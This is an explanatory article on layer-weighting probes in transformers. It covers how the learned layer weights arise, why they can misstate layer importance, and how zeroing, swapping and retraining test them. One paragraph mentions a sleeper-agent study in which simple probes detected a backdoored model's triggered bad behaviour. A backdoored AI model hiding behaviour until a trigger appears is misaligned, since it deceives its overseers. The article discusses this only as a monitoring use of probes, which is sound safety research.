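# Which layers of a transformer matter: checking learned probe weights by ablation

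## What a layer-weighting probe is and what its weights are taken to show

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. To find out what a model represents, and at what depth, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, on the vectors that the layers produce. A layer-weighting probe takes a weighted average of the vectors from all the layers, and it learns the weights from the same examples as the rest of the classifier.

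Papers that use such a probe tend to plot the learned weights against depth and interpret the plot as showing which layers are important. This interpretation is plausible, and it can be checked directly by changing or removing a layer and measuring how far performance falls. Before running the check, one has to know what the weights multiply and what "important" means.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

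A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector $h_0$ for each. Every layer then updates the vector of each token. The hidden state $h_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so it produces 32 hidden states for each token.

A layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write out the standard case. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. If $u_\ell$ stands for the sum of what those two parts produce, then

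$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + u_\ell, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad h_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell .$$

(Both equations leave out some rescaling steps, known as layer normalisation.) This running sum is the residual stream. Neighbouring hidden states are similar because they differ by a single term. The hidden state $h_{20}$ is the starting vector plus the outputs of the first twenty layers, so layer 20's output is only the last term in that sum.

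### The linear probe

The basic method is simple, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains. One runs the model on labelled examples, records the hidden states, and trains a classifier to predict the label from them. The model stays frozen, meaning that training changes only the probe. The label can be a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a review, or whether the model answered a question correctly. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe on layer $\ell$ computes

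$$p = \sigma(v \cdot h_\ell + b).$$

Here $v$ is a list of learned numbers, one for each coordinate of the hidden state. The dot product $v \cdot h_\ell$ multiplies each number in $v$ by the matching coordinate of $h_\ell$ and adds up the results. The learned offset $b$ shifts the total, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, so that $p$ can serve as a probability. Researchers usually keep the probe this simple on purpose, because a more powerful classifier might compute the property itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about the hidden states.

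A transformer has a hidden state for every token at every layer, so whoever trains a probe has to choose a token and a layer. The choice of token usually follows from what the probe is meant to predict. For example, *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) predicts whether a model's answer is correct from the hidden state at either the last token of the prompt or the last token of the answer. The layer is harder to choose in advance.

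### Letting the probe weight the layers

Kyriakou and colleagues leave the choice of layer to training. Their probe has one free parameter $w_\ell$ for each of the $L$ layers and turns these parameters into layer weights with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{\exp(w_\ell)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} \exp(w_k)} .$$

The exponentials make every weight positive and the division makes the weights sum to one, so $\alpha_\ell$ is layer $\ell$'s share of an average. The probe forms that average, the pooled state, and applies the usual linear read-out to it:

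$$\bar h = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(v \cdot \bar h + b).$$

Training fits $w$, $v$ and $b$ together. Because averaging and taking a dot product are both linear, their order makes no difference. Define the layer score $s_\ell = v \cdot h_\ell$, the number that the read-out gives for one layer's hidden state. Then

$$v \cdot \bar h = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell \,(v \cdot h_\ell) = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell s_\ell .$$

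A layer-weighting probe is therefore equivalent to $L$ linear probes that share one $v$ and whose scores are averaged. Layer $\ell$ contributes $\alpha_\ell s_\ell$ to the output, but a plot of the weights shows only $\alpha_\ell$. Sharing $v$ also assumes that a given coordinate means roughly the same thing at every layer, which Kyriakou and colleagues expect because of the residual stream.

Putting the running sum into the formula for the pooled state gives something that the plots hide:

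$$\bar h = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\alpha_k + \alpha_{k+1} + \dots + \alpha_L)\, u_k .$$

The total weight on layer $k$'s output is the sum of the weights on its own hidden state and all later ones. (If the probe rescales each hidden state before averaging, this holds only roughly.) In a 32-layer model with equal layer weights, the plot is flat, yet the first layer's output counts in full and the last layer's counts at 1/32. A peak at layer 20 therefore describes the residual stream after layer 20, and it need not reflect anything that layer 20 computes.

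### Where the scheme comes from, and the claim people make with it

The weighting scheme is older than its use on transformers. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for ELMo, a system that supplied word vectors to other language software. ELMo used a recurrent network with two layers, so it mixed only three vectors per word, the input vector and one from each layer. Its formula also multiplies the average by a scale factor, which a linear probe doesn't need because $v$ can absorb any constant.

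ELMo's layer weights were meant to improve performance, but most of the gain came from adding ELMo's vectors, and little came from how they were weighted. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, a system without ELMo scored 80.8 on F1, a measure of answer accuracy. Adding only ELMo's top layer raised the score to 84.7. Using all three layers gave 85.0 when the weights were held close to a plain average and 85.2 when they were allowed to vary. Two rather different weightings performed nearly alike, which is a first reason to interpret the weights with care.

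Layer-weighting probes are attractive because they need fewer training runs and parameters than a separate probe for each layer. For a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, training a linear probe on each layer takes 32 runs and 131,104 parameters in all. A layer-weighting probe takes one run and 4,129 parameters, just 32 more than a probe on a single layer. It can also combine information that the model spreads over several layers. Kodge and Roy (2021) made a similar case in *BERMo* for adding layer weights to BERT, a 12-layer transformer that they then trained further. They argued that one scalar per layer is a negligible addition to a network with about 84 million parameters.

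Researchers soon began to report the weights themselves as results. Peters and colleagues plotted them for each of their tasks. The same group's *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) did so for a transformer, and found that in two tasks, recognising names and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the weights were high for the word vectors and the first layer above them. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) then popularised the interpretation of a high weight as a sign that a layer holds more of the relevant information.

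A stronger version appeared in November 2025 in *LAYA* (Vessio, 2025), which replaces the last stage of an image classifier with a module that takes a weighted average of vectors from all the layers. Small adapters first bring the vectors to a common size. A scoring network then computes the layer weights from all of them, so the weights differ from one image to the next. Vessio presents these weights as relevance scores that "explicitly quantify the contribution of each representation to the final decision". He also suggests that layers with consistently negligible weight may be good candidates for removal.

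### Three meanings of "this layer matters"

That suggestion is an inference from a weight inside a read-out module to the value of a layer inside the network. The inference is easy to make because the word "important" covers at least three separate claims, each of which needs a different measurement.

| What "this layer matters" can mean | What measures it |
|---|---|
| The trained probe relies on the layer | The fall in the probe's performance when one disables the layer inside the finished probe, by zeroing its weight or swapping its score for another example's |
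| The layer holds information about the property | The single-layer score, which is the performance of a probe trained on that layer alone; retraining the full probe without the layer shows whether the other layers can make up for its loss |
| The model itself uses the layer | Model ablation: removing or replacing the layer's output in the running model and measuring what happens to the model's own behaviour |

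A layer weight is a value learned in training one particular probe, so it is closest to the measurement in the first row, though it is not the same as any of them.

The first two rows differ whenever layers duplicate one another. Suppose layers 15 and 16 hold almost the same information and training happens to put the weight on layer 16. Disabling layer 16 then damages the probe, while disabling layer 15 has no effect, even though a probe trained on layer 15 alone would do just as well.

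For a single-layer score, Barez and colleagues recommend a control that retrains the same probe on randomly assigned labels. Only the margin over that control counts as evidence about the hidden states. A low score does not show that the information is absent, since the layer may hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

A transformer's residual stream can hold information from earlier computation that later layers never use. Huang and Chang (2025) show this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a 12-layer vision transformer that they trained to count black shapes in simple images, which it did without error. The model treats image patches as tokens and reads its answer from one extra token, the CLS token. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens. They also ran the model on pairs of images with different counts, copied one token's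 hidden state from the first run into the second at a chosen layer, and checked whether the answer changed.

In the final layers, a probe could read the count from a single shape's token with more than 90% accuracy, yet copying that token across did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the same token, but copying it could flip the answer from 1 to 2. Probes could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, although that token affected the answer only near the end. These results come from one small model on artificial images, and the copying replaces a token's whole hidden state, not one layer's output. They still show that being able to read information at a layer does not necessarily mean the model uses it there.

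Which row matters depends on the purpose. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model with hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. Simple linear probes detected the triggered behaviour almost perfectly. Such a monitor needs the information to be present, but it works whether or not the model uses the direction the probe found. Explaining how the model produces the behaviour requires the third row.

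### The gap and how to score it

All the tests in the table that change a component and compare performance use the same subtraction. The gap is the metric of the intact system minus the metric after the change:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{intact}) - P(\text{changed}).$$

If a probe scores 0.80 with every layer in place and 0.76 with layer 12 disabled, the gap for layer 12 is 0.04. A positive gap means the layer helped, while a negative gap means the probe does better without it. If lower scores are better, one has to reverse the subtraction to keep that meaning.

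For $P$, researchers who study probes often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If a probe gives two correct answers the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and three wrong answers 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC measures discrimination and depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

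However, halving the scores would make them poor probabilities, which expected calibration error (ECE) measures. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the distances, weighted by bin size. Suppose five answers have a confidence of 0.9 and three are right, so the distance is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Five more have a confidence of 0.3 and one is right, so the distance is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The ECE is then 0.2. Lower is better, so this metric needs the reversed subtraction.

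A method can have a good ECE without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kyriakou and colleagues include a baseline that labels answers right or wrong at random, at the rate found in the training data. On one of their question sets, this baseline had an average ECE of 0.04 across languages, better than the 0.12 their probe had on French, its training language. But the baseline's AUROC was 0.50, against the probe's 0.82.

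To compare layer weights with gaps across a whole model, the usual statistic is Spearman's rho, the correlation between two rankings. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose four layers have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and gaps of 0.05, 0.06, 0.01 and 0. The two rankings agree except that the first two layers trade places. With $d$ for the difference between a layer's two ranks and $n$ for the number of layers,

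$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8 .$$

Vessio ran this kind of comparison on LAYA. For each test image, he masked one layer's vector at a time, recorded how far the classifier's confidence in its prediction fell, and correlated those falls with the layer weights. The average rho was 0.86 on pictures of clothing and 0.83 on small photographs of objects. These averages are weaker support than they look, because both networks had only three layers for the module to weight. With three layers and no ties, rho can take only four values, and a random order has a one-in-six chance of giving a perfect 1.

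The third test, on paintings, is the closest to a layer-weighting probe because it used a frozen transformer with 12 layers. Rho was 0.36 in this test. The weights were much better at identifying one influential layer than at ranking all 12. Masking the layer with the largest weight cut confidence by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.06 for a layer picked at random. These results are compatible because the module put nearly all its weight on four layers, and the order of the other eight, whose weights were all close to zero, was probably nearly arbitrary.

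Even a rho near 1 would have shown only which layers the trained module relies on. A layer that gets no weight from the module still feeds every layer above it, so model ablation is needed to test whether the network can do without that layer.

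## Training the probe: what makes a layer weight large or small

Training adjusts the layer weights and the probe's other parameters together, in small steps from some starting point, to lower the probe's error. A layer's final weight is its value when training stops. Because this process doesn't measure how useful each layer is, a layer can end up with a large weight for reasons that have little to do with its importance. Most of these reasons have a known remedy.

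### How training moves a weight

Suppose the label $y$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and the probe minimises cross-entropy, the standard loss for probabilities. Gradient descent changes each free parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss. For the parameter $w_\ell$ behind layer $\ell$'s weight, the slope on one example is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w_\ell} = (p-y)\,\alpha_\ell\,(s_\ell-\bar s), \qquad \bar s=\sum_k \alpha_k s_k ,$$

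where $\bar s$ is the pooled score. The parameter moves against the slope, so a layer gains weight when its score lies above the pooled score on positive examples and below it on negative ones. The factor $p-y$ is the probe's error on the example, which means that examples the probe already gets right with confidence hardly move the weights. The factor $\alpha_\ell$ makes a small weight slow to change.

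In this formula, a layer's usefulness affects its weight only through its score $s_\ell$. The score also depends on how large the numbers in the hidden state are and on a read-out $v$ that all the layers share.

### The size of the activations

Multiplying every number in a layer's hidden states by ten doesn't change the information the layer holds, but it makes the layer's score ten times as large. Suppose layer A's scores typically have a magnitude around 10 and layer B's around 0.1. For the two to contribute equally, A needs a weight of 0.01 and B a weight of 0.99. In a plot of these weights, the probe would appear to use almost only layer B.

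A layer with tiny activations can also have a large weight while contributing almost nothing. Because the weights sum to one, a weight of 0.9 on such a layer leaves only 0.1 for all the others. This shrinks the pooled state, but a larger $v$ can compensate.

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, using SUPERB, their benchmark of 15 speech tasks. The models they tested turn a recording into a sequence of vectors, one for each short slice of audio, and most pass these vectors through a stack of transformer layers. For each task, Yang and colleagues froze the model and trained a small network on a weighted average of its layers, using the weighting scheme described above. In the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, the last layer had very small values compared with the other layers and an extremely large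 weight. Yet the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 held little useful information when they tested it alone. They inferred that the weights both even out the scale of the layers and pick out the informative ones.

The remedy is to normalise the hidden states. Yang and colleagues trained again after applying layer normalisation to every hidden state, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Task performance did not change. *LLM Microscope* (2025), a study of what a language model's internals reveal about the correctness of its answers, rescaled each coordinate by its mean and variance over a separate set of questions. Classifiers trained with and without this step performed almost identically. Normalisation is still worth doing when the weights are to be interpreted, because a probe can reach the same accuracy with quite different weights.

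Researchers drew conclusions from weight plots before the SUPERB result, and they still do. In *UNISPEECH-SAT*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) plotted the weights of a speech model and concluded that its shallow layers learn who is speaking while its top layers learn content and meaning. In *HydraQE* (2026), a system that rates the quality of speech translations, the weight was concentrated in layers 16 to 24, with almost none at either end. The paper takes this to suggest that the weighted average uses the underlying model as an encoder of meaning, and notes that earlier probing studies agree. Both interpretations may well be right, but a plot of $\alpha_\ell$ cannot establish them unless one also knows how large each layer's activations are. If retraining is impractical, one can instead plot $\alpha_\ell$ times the standard deviation of $s_\ell$ across examples, which is the typical amount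 by which the layer moves the probe's output.

### Normalised weights against single-layer scores

Yang and colleagues compared the normalised weights with how well each layer performed on its own. Each single-layer score required a separate training run, so they limited the comparison to odd-numbered layers and five tasks. They set the sign of every metric so that higher is better. A positive rho therefore means that layers with larger weights also tended to perform better alone.

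| Task | Spearman's rho | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Phoneme recognition (which speech sounds occur) | 0.39 | 0.031 |
| Speaker identification | 0.49 | 0.007 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.37 | 0.041 |
| Voice conversion (same words, another person's voice) | −0.69 | below 0.001 |
| Speech enhancement (removing noise) | 0.71 | below 0.001 |

Speech enhancement was the only task where the weights followed single-layer performance at all closely. In speaker identification, the layer with the largest weight was not the best-performing layer in either of the models that Yang and colleagues plotted, wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large. Performance changed smoothly with depth in these models, but the weights did not. Yang and colleagues concluded that researchers should score layers one at a time to learn how good each layer is.

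The value for voice conversion is negative because training and test conditions differ. The network that produces the new voice trains on about 60 recordings of a single target speaker, but it must then convert speech from people who were not in its training data. A layer that reveals who is speaking does no harm in training, where there is only one speaker, but in testing it lets the original voice carry over into the output. Because the weights are learned from the training data alone, they are not reduced for such layers, and normalisation cannot correct this. In this task, the best single layer beat the weighted average in every model tested layer by layer. For Data2vec Large, it reduced the distortion of the converted speech from 7.02 to 6.75.

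These correlations test only whether the weights track how much usable information each layer holds by itself, which is one meaning of importance. A probe can reasonably give an informative layer a low weight if a neighbouring layer supplies the same information. The SUPERB result is therefore good evidence against using weights to rank layers by their content, but it gives little evidence about whether the weights show which layers the trained probe relies on.

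More recent speech research has cited this finding without measuring it again. Diatlova, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *VARAN*, describe it as showing that the weights do not correlate with layer performance, which overstates the numbers in the table. Their own system avoids the scale problem differently, by giving each layer its own classifier, which can adapt to the size of that layer's activations. The system also computes new weights for every recording. But training pulls those weights towards a preset distribution over the layers, whose shape they select by trial on validation data. A layer can therefore get a large weight partly because that distribution favoured it.

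### Overlap between neighbouring layers

Even after normalisation, neighbouring layers remain similar. Suppose one moves a small amount of weight $\varepsilon$ from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell+1$. Their hidden states differ only by $u_{\ell+1}$, the output of layer $\ell+1$, so the pooled score changes by

$$\varepsilon\,(s_{\ell+1}-s_\ell)=\varepsilon\,(v\cdot u_{\ell+1}).$$

If the read-out is nearly insensitive to what layer $\ell+1$ adds, moving weight between layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ barely changes the probe's output or the loss. The training data then determine the total weight of the two layers but not how that total is divided between them.

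Overlap between layers can make plots of the weights look smooth as well as noisy. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, trained layer-weighting probes on two 12-layer BERT models, one Dutch and one multilingual. The weights mostly formed smooth curves over depth, although the probe has no information about the order of the layers. The researchers took this as a sign that the model adds and removes information gradually. The gradient could also explain it, because neighbouring layers with nearly equal scores get nearly equal updates. If all the weights start out equal, those of neighbouring layers will then stay close together. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that the individual weights are meaningful. There is better evidence that the curves are reproducible, because de Vries and colleagues found much the same shapes on two collections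 of Dutch text with equivalent labels.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) trained probes to predict which steps in a model's written reasoning are important. Probes on individual layers reached similar accuracy. In a case like this, a ranking of the layers by weight cannot reflect large differences in what each one holds. A probe that used all layers and token positions outperformed every single-layer probe, which suggests that layers also complement one another. However, the single-layer probes received only an average over positions, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from combining layers.

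It is better to interpret the total weight of a block of neighbouring layers than the weight of a single layer, because "layers 13 to 16 have 40% of the weight" is a much more stable finding than "layer 14 has the largest weight".

### Credit for earlier layers

Block totals still do not show which layers produced the information. Because layer $k$'s output $u_k$ stays in the residual stream, it enters the pooled state with the sum of the weights from layer $k$ upward. Call this sum the output's share:

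$$C_k=\sum_{\ell=k}^{L}\alpha_\ell .$$

The share $C_k$ is 1 for the first layer and never increases with depth. The weight of layer $k$ is the drop in share from that layer to the next, $\alpha_k=C_k-C_{k+1}$.

If a probe puts a weight of 0.1 on layer 5, 0.2 on layer 12 and 0.7 on layer 20, the outputs of layers 1 to 5 enter the pooled state with a share of 1, those of layers 6 to 12 with 0.9, those of layers 13 to 20 with 0.7, and those of later layers with 0. Layer 20 has by far the largest weight in the plot, but its own output has a smaller share than layer 3's.

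No choice of weights could change this, since positive weights cannot give a later layer's output a larger share than an earlier one's. Only the read-out can emphasise what layer 20 adds, and it can do so only if layer 20 writes in directions that the earlier layers write little to.

Normalising the layers makes the formula approximate. If one divides each $h_\ell$ by its size $r_\ell$, $u_k$ enters with the share $\sum_{\ell\ge k}\alpha_\ell/r_\ell$, and $r_\ell$ differs from token to token. Layer normalisation also subtracts a mean, which does not affect the argument. If hidden states grow with depth, an early output makes up less of each later state, so a peak at layer 20 brings in less of it. A later output's share still cannot exceed an earlier one's. If the exact shares matter, one can divide each layer by a constant, such as its average size over the training set. This removes most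 of the scale problem and keeps the shares the same for all tokens.

### Where BERT's weights lie and where its gains come from

The credit problem helps explain a result that Tenney and colleagues reported in 2019. They probed the 24-layer BERT-large on eight labelling tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing), and measured the role of the layers in two ways.

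The first measure uses the layer weights and summarises them by their centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by $\alpha_\ell$:

$$\bar E_\alpha=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\,\alpha_\ell .$$

Here layer 0 is the starting vector, which Tenney and colleagues also included in their probe. The centre of gravity equals $C_1+C_2+\dots+C_L$, so it is also the sum of the shares with which the layer outputs enter the pooled state. It can mislead when the weights are spread out, because equal weights on BERT-large give a centre of gravity of 12, the same as a sharp peak at layer 12. Tenney and colleagues therefore also reported how far the weights were from uniform. The weights were close to uniform for two of their tasks, both concerned with meaning.

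The second measure, cumulative scoring, does not use the values of the weights. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, the first on layer 0 alone, the next on layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full stack. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the improvement when the probe gets access to it, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$\Delta_\ell=\text{Score}(\text{layers }0\text{ to }\ell)-\text{Score}(\text{layers }0\text{ to }\ell-1), \qquad \bar E_\Delta=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta_\ell}.$$

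Suppose a model has four layers, and the scores of the successive probes are 0.60, 0.76, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.85. The gains are 0.16, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01, so the expected layer is 0.38/0.25, or about 1.5. If the full probe has weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.30 on layers 0 to 4, its centre of gravity is 2.95, which is in the upper half of the model even though the expected layer is in the lower half.

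BERT-large showed the same pattern. For many tasks the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples, which a probe can guess from shallow cues long before the model resolves the difficult ones. In support of this, the probe got 89% of part-of-speech tags right from layer 0 alone. De Vries and colleagues later found something similar in Dutch, where the probes on every layer of both their models all chose the correct tag for 85% of the test words.

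The two measures can both be right because they measure different things. Cumulative scoring adds layers from the bottom up and credits the first layer at which an example becomes solvable. The full probe can use every layer from the start, and a later hidden state contains the early layers' outputs as well as the information that resolves the hard cases. If all the weight lies in layers 9 to 20, the outputs of layers 1 to 7 still have a share of 1. (BERT rescales the running sum after every addition, so for BERT this is only roughly true.) The error term in the gradient also pushes weight toward later layers, because once the probe gets the easy examples right, most of the remaining gradient comes from the hard ones. This fits another observation by Tenney and colleagues, that the highest weights tend to fall on or just after the last layers that still improve the score.

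Cumulative scoring is also biased, because its results depend on the order in which layers are added. When two layers hold the same information, the lower one gets credit for the whole gain, whereas adding layers from the top down would credit the upper one. Cumulative scores are a useful check on the learned weights, but this bias means they can't be treated as ground truth.

The measures also disagreed in the Dutch study, where the weights peaked in layers 5 to 9 of 12 and the gains came earlier. Both studies used BERT models from 2018 and 2019, which learned to fill in missing words and are small by current standards, so the layer numbers may not apply to the language models of 2026. In BERT-large, both measures put part-of-speech tagging earliest, followed by sentence structure, the roles of participants in an event, and coreference. This order of tasks is more reliable than a ranking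 of layers within one task. Scale and overlap are properties of the model and are the same for every task, so they distort comparisons between tasks much less.

### The classifier on top

The weights also depend on how the classifier can use the average it receives. Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, trained two classifiers for each of several speech tasks and compared the layer weights learned with each. For emotion recognition, the small classifier averaged the recording over time and applied a linear read-out. The large one was ECAPA-TDNN, a network with over seven million parameters that can use the order and timing of sounds.

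For emotion recognition with the linear classifier, the weight fell only on layers above the ninth in the four models with 12 transformer layers, and only on the last layer in HuBERT and WavLM. With the larger classifier, the weights spread out and shifted towards lower layers, and in Data2vec they fell mainly on the first two. Zaiem and colleagues suggest that the linear classifier may have picked up on the words people used, and the larger one on the sound of their voices. The frozen models were the same in both cases, so whether a paper located emotion at the top or the bottom of Data2vec would have depended on which classifier it used. The choice of classifier had much less effect in some other tasks. For speaker verification, the weights stayed on low layers with either one, and in speech recognition the shift was hard to interpret.

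Zaiem and colleagues then swapped the layer weights between the two classifiers. They fixed the weights learned with one classifier and trained the other on top of them, again for emotion recognition. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Large, own weights | Large, other's weights | Linear, own weights | Linear, other's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Large | 77.6 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
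| WavLM Base | 72.5 | 71.6 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Data2vec Large | 71.3 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 63.9 |
| Data2vec Base | 72.1 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

The large classifier gained almost five points on average from having its own weights. The linear classifier's own weights were concentrated near the top of the model, but replacing them with very different ones changed its accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The linear result is more worrying for anyone who interprets a layer-weighting probe, because such a probe is linear. The test covered one task and four models, but it shows that a linear probe can learn sharply peaked weights that its accuracy does not depend on.

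Weights are therefore comparable only between probes that use the same classifier, so any report of them should name the classifier. A larger classifier is not necessarily better, because it may compute the property itself, which is why probes are kept simple.

### Random seeds and the learning rate

The random seed sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. It can affect which solution training reaches, because a layer-weighting probe multiplies two sets of learned parameters, $\alpha$ and $v$, and such a problem can have several good solutions. A weight that drops by chance early in training can also stay low. Under plain gradient descent, a layer whose weight has dropped to 0.001 moves a hundred times more slowly than one at 0.1 with the same scores, because the slope includes the factor $\alpha_\ell$. The differences between seeds can be larger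 than the differences a researcher wants to interpret. In the confidence probe of Kyriakou and colleagues, for example, the weights varied more across seeds than across training languages.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affects how far the weights move from their starting values. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. For one layer's weight to reach ten times another's, their parameters have to differ by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. At a learning rate of 0.0001, this takes about 11,500 steps even if the two parameters move steadily in opposite directions. At 0.01, it takes about 115. Similar weights across layers may therefore mean only that the learning rate was low or training was short.

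Yang and colleagues found that the learning rate can change which model looks better. With a rate of 0.001, wav2vec 2.0 Base identified 75% of speakers correctly and HuBERT Base 70%. With a rate of 0.01, the figures were 74% and 81%. They reported only accuracy for this comparison, so the learning rate's effect on the layer weights is unknown, but a setting that changes HuBERT's accuracy by eleven points could easily change the weights too.

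### A training recipe

Every layer should be normalised before training, either with layer normalisation or by dividing each layer by a constant measured on the training set. All the probes whose weights are to be compared should use the same classifier, chosen in advance. Setting all the free parameters $w_\ell$ to zero at the start gives every layer the same weight, so any later difference between the weights comes from training. Training should continue until the weights stop changing, which can happen after accuracy has levelled off.

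A layer's weight can vary with the random seed, so it is best to train the probe with at least five seeds and report the mean weight and its spread across seeds, both for each layer and for blocks of neighbouring layers. If the order of two layers changes from seed to seed, the weights do not support ranking one above the other.

A useful control is the same probe trained with every weight fixed at $1/L$, which makes it an ordinary logistic regression on the average hidden state. With a small penalty on the size of $v$, this regression has a single best solution, so the seed no longer matters once training has converged. If the learned weights beat the equal ones on the same held-out examples by clearly more than the spread between seeds, the learned differences between layers improve performance. If the two probes perform alike, as Kyriakou and colleagues found with theirs, there is no performance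 reason to prefer the learned weights to equal ones, however distinct their peak.

When the layer weights are a main result, two additional experiments are worth the computing time. The first is to train single-layer probes alongside the weighted one, as *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) does for three sizes of Llama 3 in a study of analogical reasoning. The second is to apply the exchange that Zaiem and colleagues performed to seeds, by fixing the weights from one seed, retraining the read-out, and repeating this with the weights from another seed. If accuracy stays the same, the difference between the two sets of weights does not affect how well the probe works.

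## Removing a layer from the probe: zeroing, swapping and retraining

Exchanging weights between seeds tests a whole set of layer weights at once. To test a single layer, one removes it from the probe and measures the gap. One can remove it by setting its weight to zero, swapping its score for another example's, or retraining the probe without it. None of these methods changes the language model, so one pass over the data provides all the hidden states.

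Zeroing and swapping also keep the trained read-out $v$. One can therefore store the layer scores $s_{i,\ell}=v\cdot h_{i,\ell}$ in a table, with a row for each test example $i$ and a column for each layer, and work from that table alone. The pooled score, written $\bar s$ in the gradient formula above, gets the symbol $Z$ here:

$$Z_i=\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\, s_{i,\ell}.$$

The formulas below leave out the index $i$ where they concern a single example.

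### Zeroing a layer's weight

Zeroing measures how much a finished probe loses when it has to do without a layer and cannot adjust.

1. Compute the metric for the intact probe on the test set.
2. Set the layer's free parameter $w_\ell$, also called its logit, to minus infinity. Its exponential is then zero, so the softmax gives layer $\ell$ no weight and raises every other weight to $\alpha_k/(1-\alpha_\ell)$.
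3. Recompute the pooled score with the new weights, keeping $v$ and $b$ as they are.
4. Compute the metric again and subtract it from the first value. The difference is the zeroing gap.

The effect on one example takes a line of algebra. Removing the layer's term from the sum and rescaling the rest gives

$$Z'=\frac{Z-\alpha_\ell s_\ell}{1-\alpha_\ell}=Z+\frac{\alpha_\ell}{1-\alpha_\ell}\,(Z-s_\ell).$$

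The fraction is the weight expressed as odds, which is 1 for a weight of 0.5 and 1/9 for a weight of 0.1. The bracket is the layer's disagreement with the pool. The change in the pooled score is the product of the two, so it is small if either factor is small. A layer with half the total weight has no zeroing gap if its score equals the pooled score on every example. A residual stream can easily come close to this case, because neighbouring layers have similar scores. A layer can therefore have a large weight and contain a lot of relevant information, yet have a zeroing gap near zero.

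AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the rescaling in step 2 does not affect it, and zeroing a layer amounts to deleting the term $\alpha_\ell s_\ell$ from the sum. This deletion can change the AUROC only if it changes the order of the examples. For example, if a layer's score is always half the pooled score, removing the layer changes every $Z$ but not the AUROC. The rescaling does affect metrics that depend on the size of the probabilities, such as ECE.

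The same formula works for a group of layers. If the group has total weight $A$ and its scores have weighted average $s_W$, the change is $\frac{A}{1-A}(Z-s_W)$. Kyriakou and colleagues zero three neighbouring layers at a time because a layer's immediate neighbours can otherwise make up for its absence.

### The correlation built into the zeroing gap

Researchers often compare layer weights with zeroing gaps to find out whether the weights are trustworthy. The comparison is partly circular, because the weight is a factor in the effect. Rearranging the formula makes this easier to see:

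$$Z'-Z=\alpha_\ell\,(Z'-s_\ell).$$

The change equals the plain weight $\alpha_\ell$ times the difference between the layer and the average of the other layers, a difference that does not depend on $\alpha_\ell$. A layer therefore can have a large gap if its weight is large, but must have a gap near zero if its weight is tiny, whatever information it holds.

How much correlation this produces depends on how widely the two factors vary. If weights and disagreements are unrelated and both follow log-normal distributions (their logarithms follow a bell curve) with equal spread, the rank correlation between a layer's weight and the size of the change is about 0.7, even though the calculation doesn't include the layers' usefulness. The size of the change is not the same as the gap in performance, since a change can help or harm. But if most layers help at least a little, much of this correlation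 carries over to the gaps.

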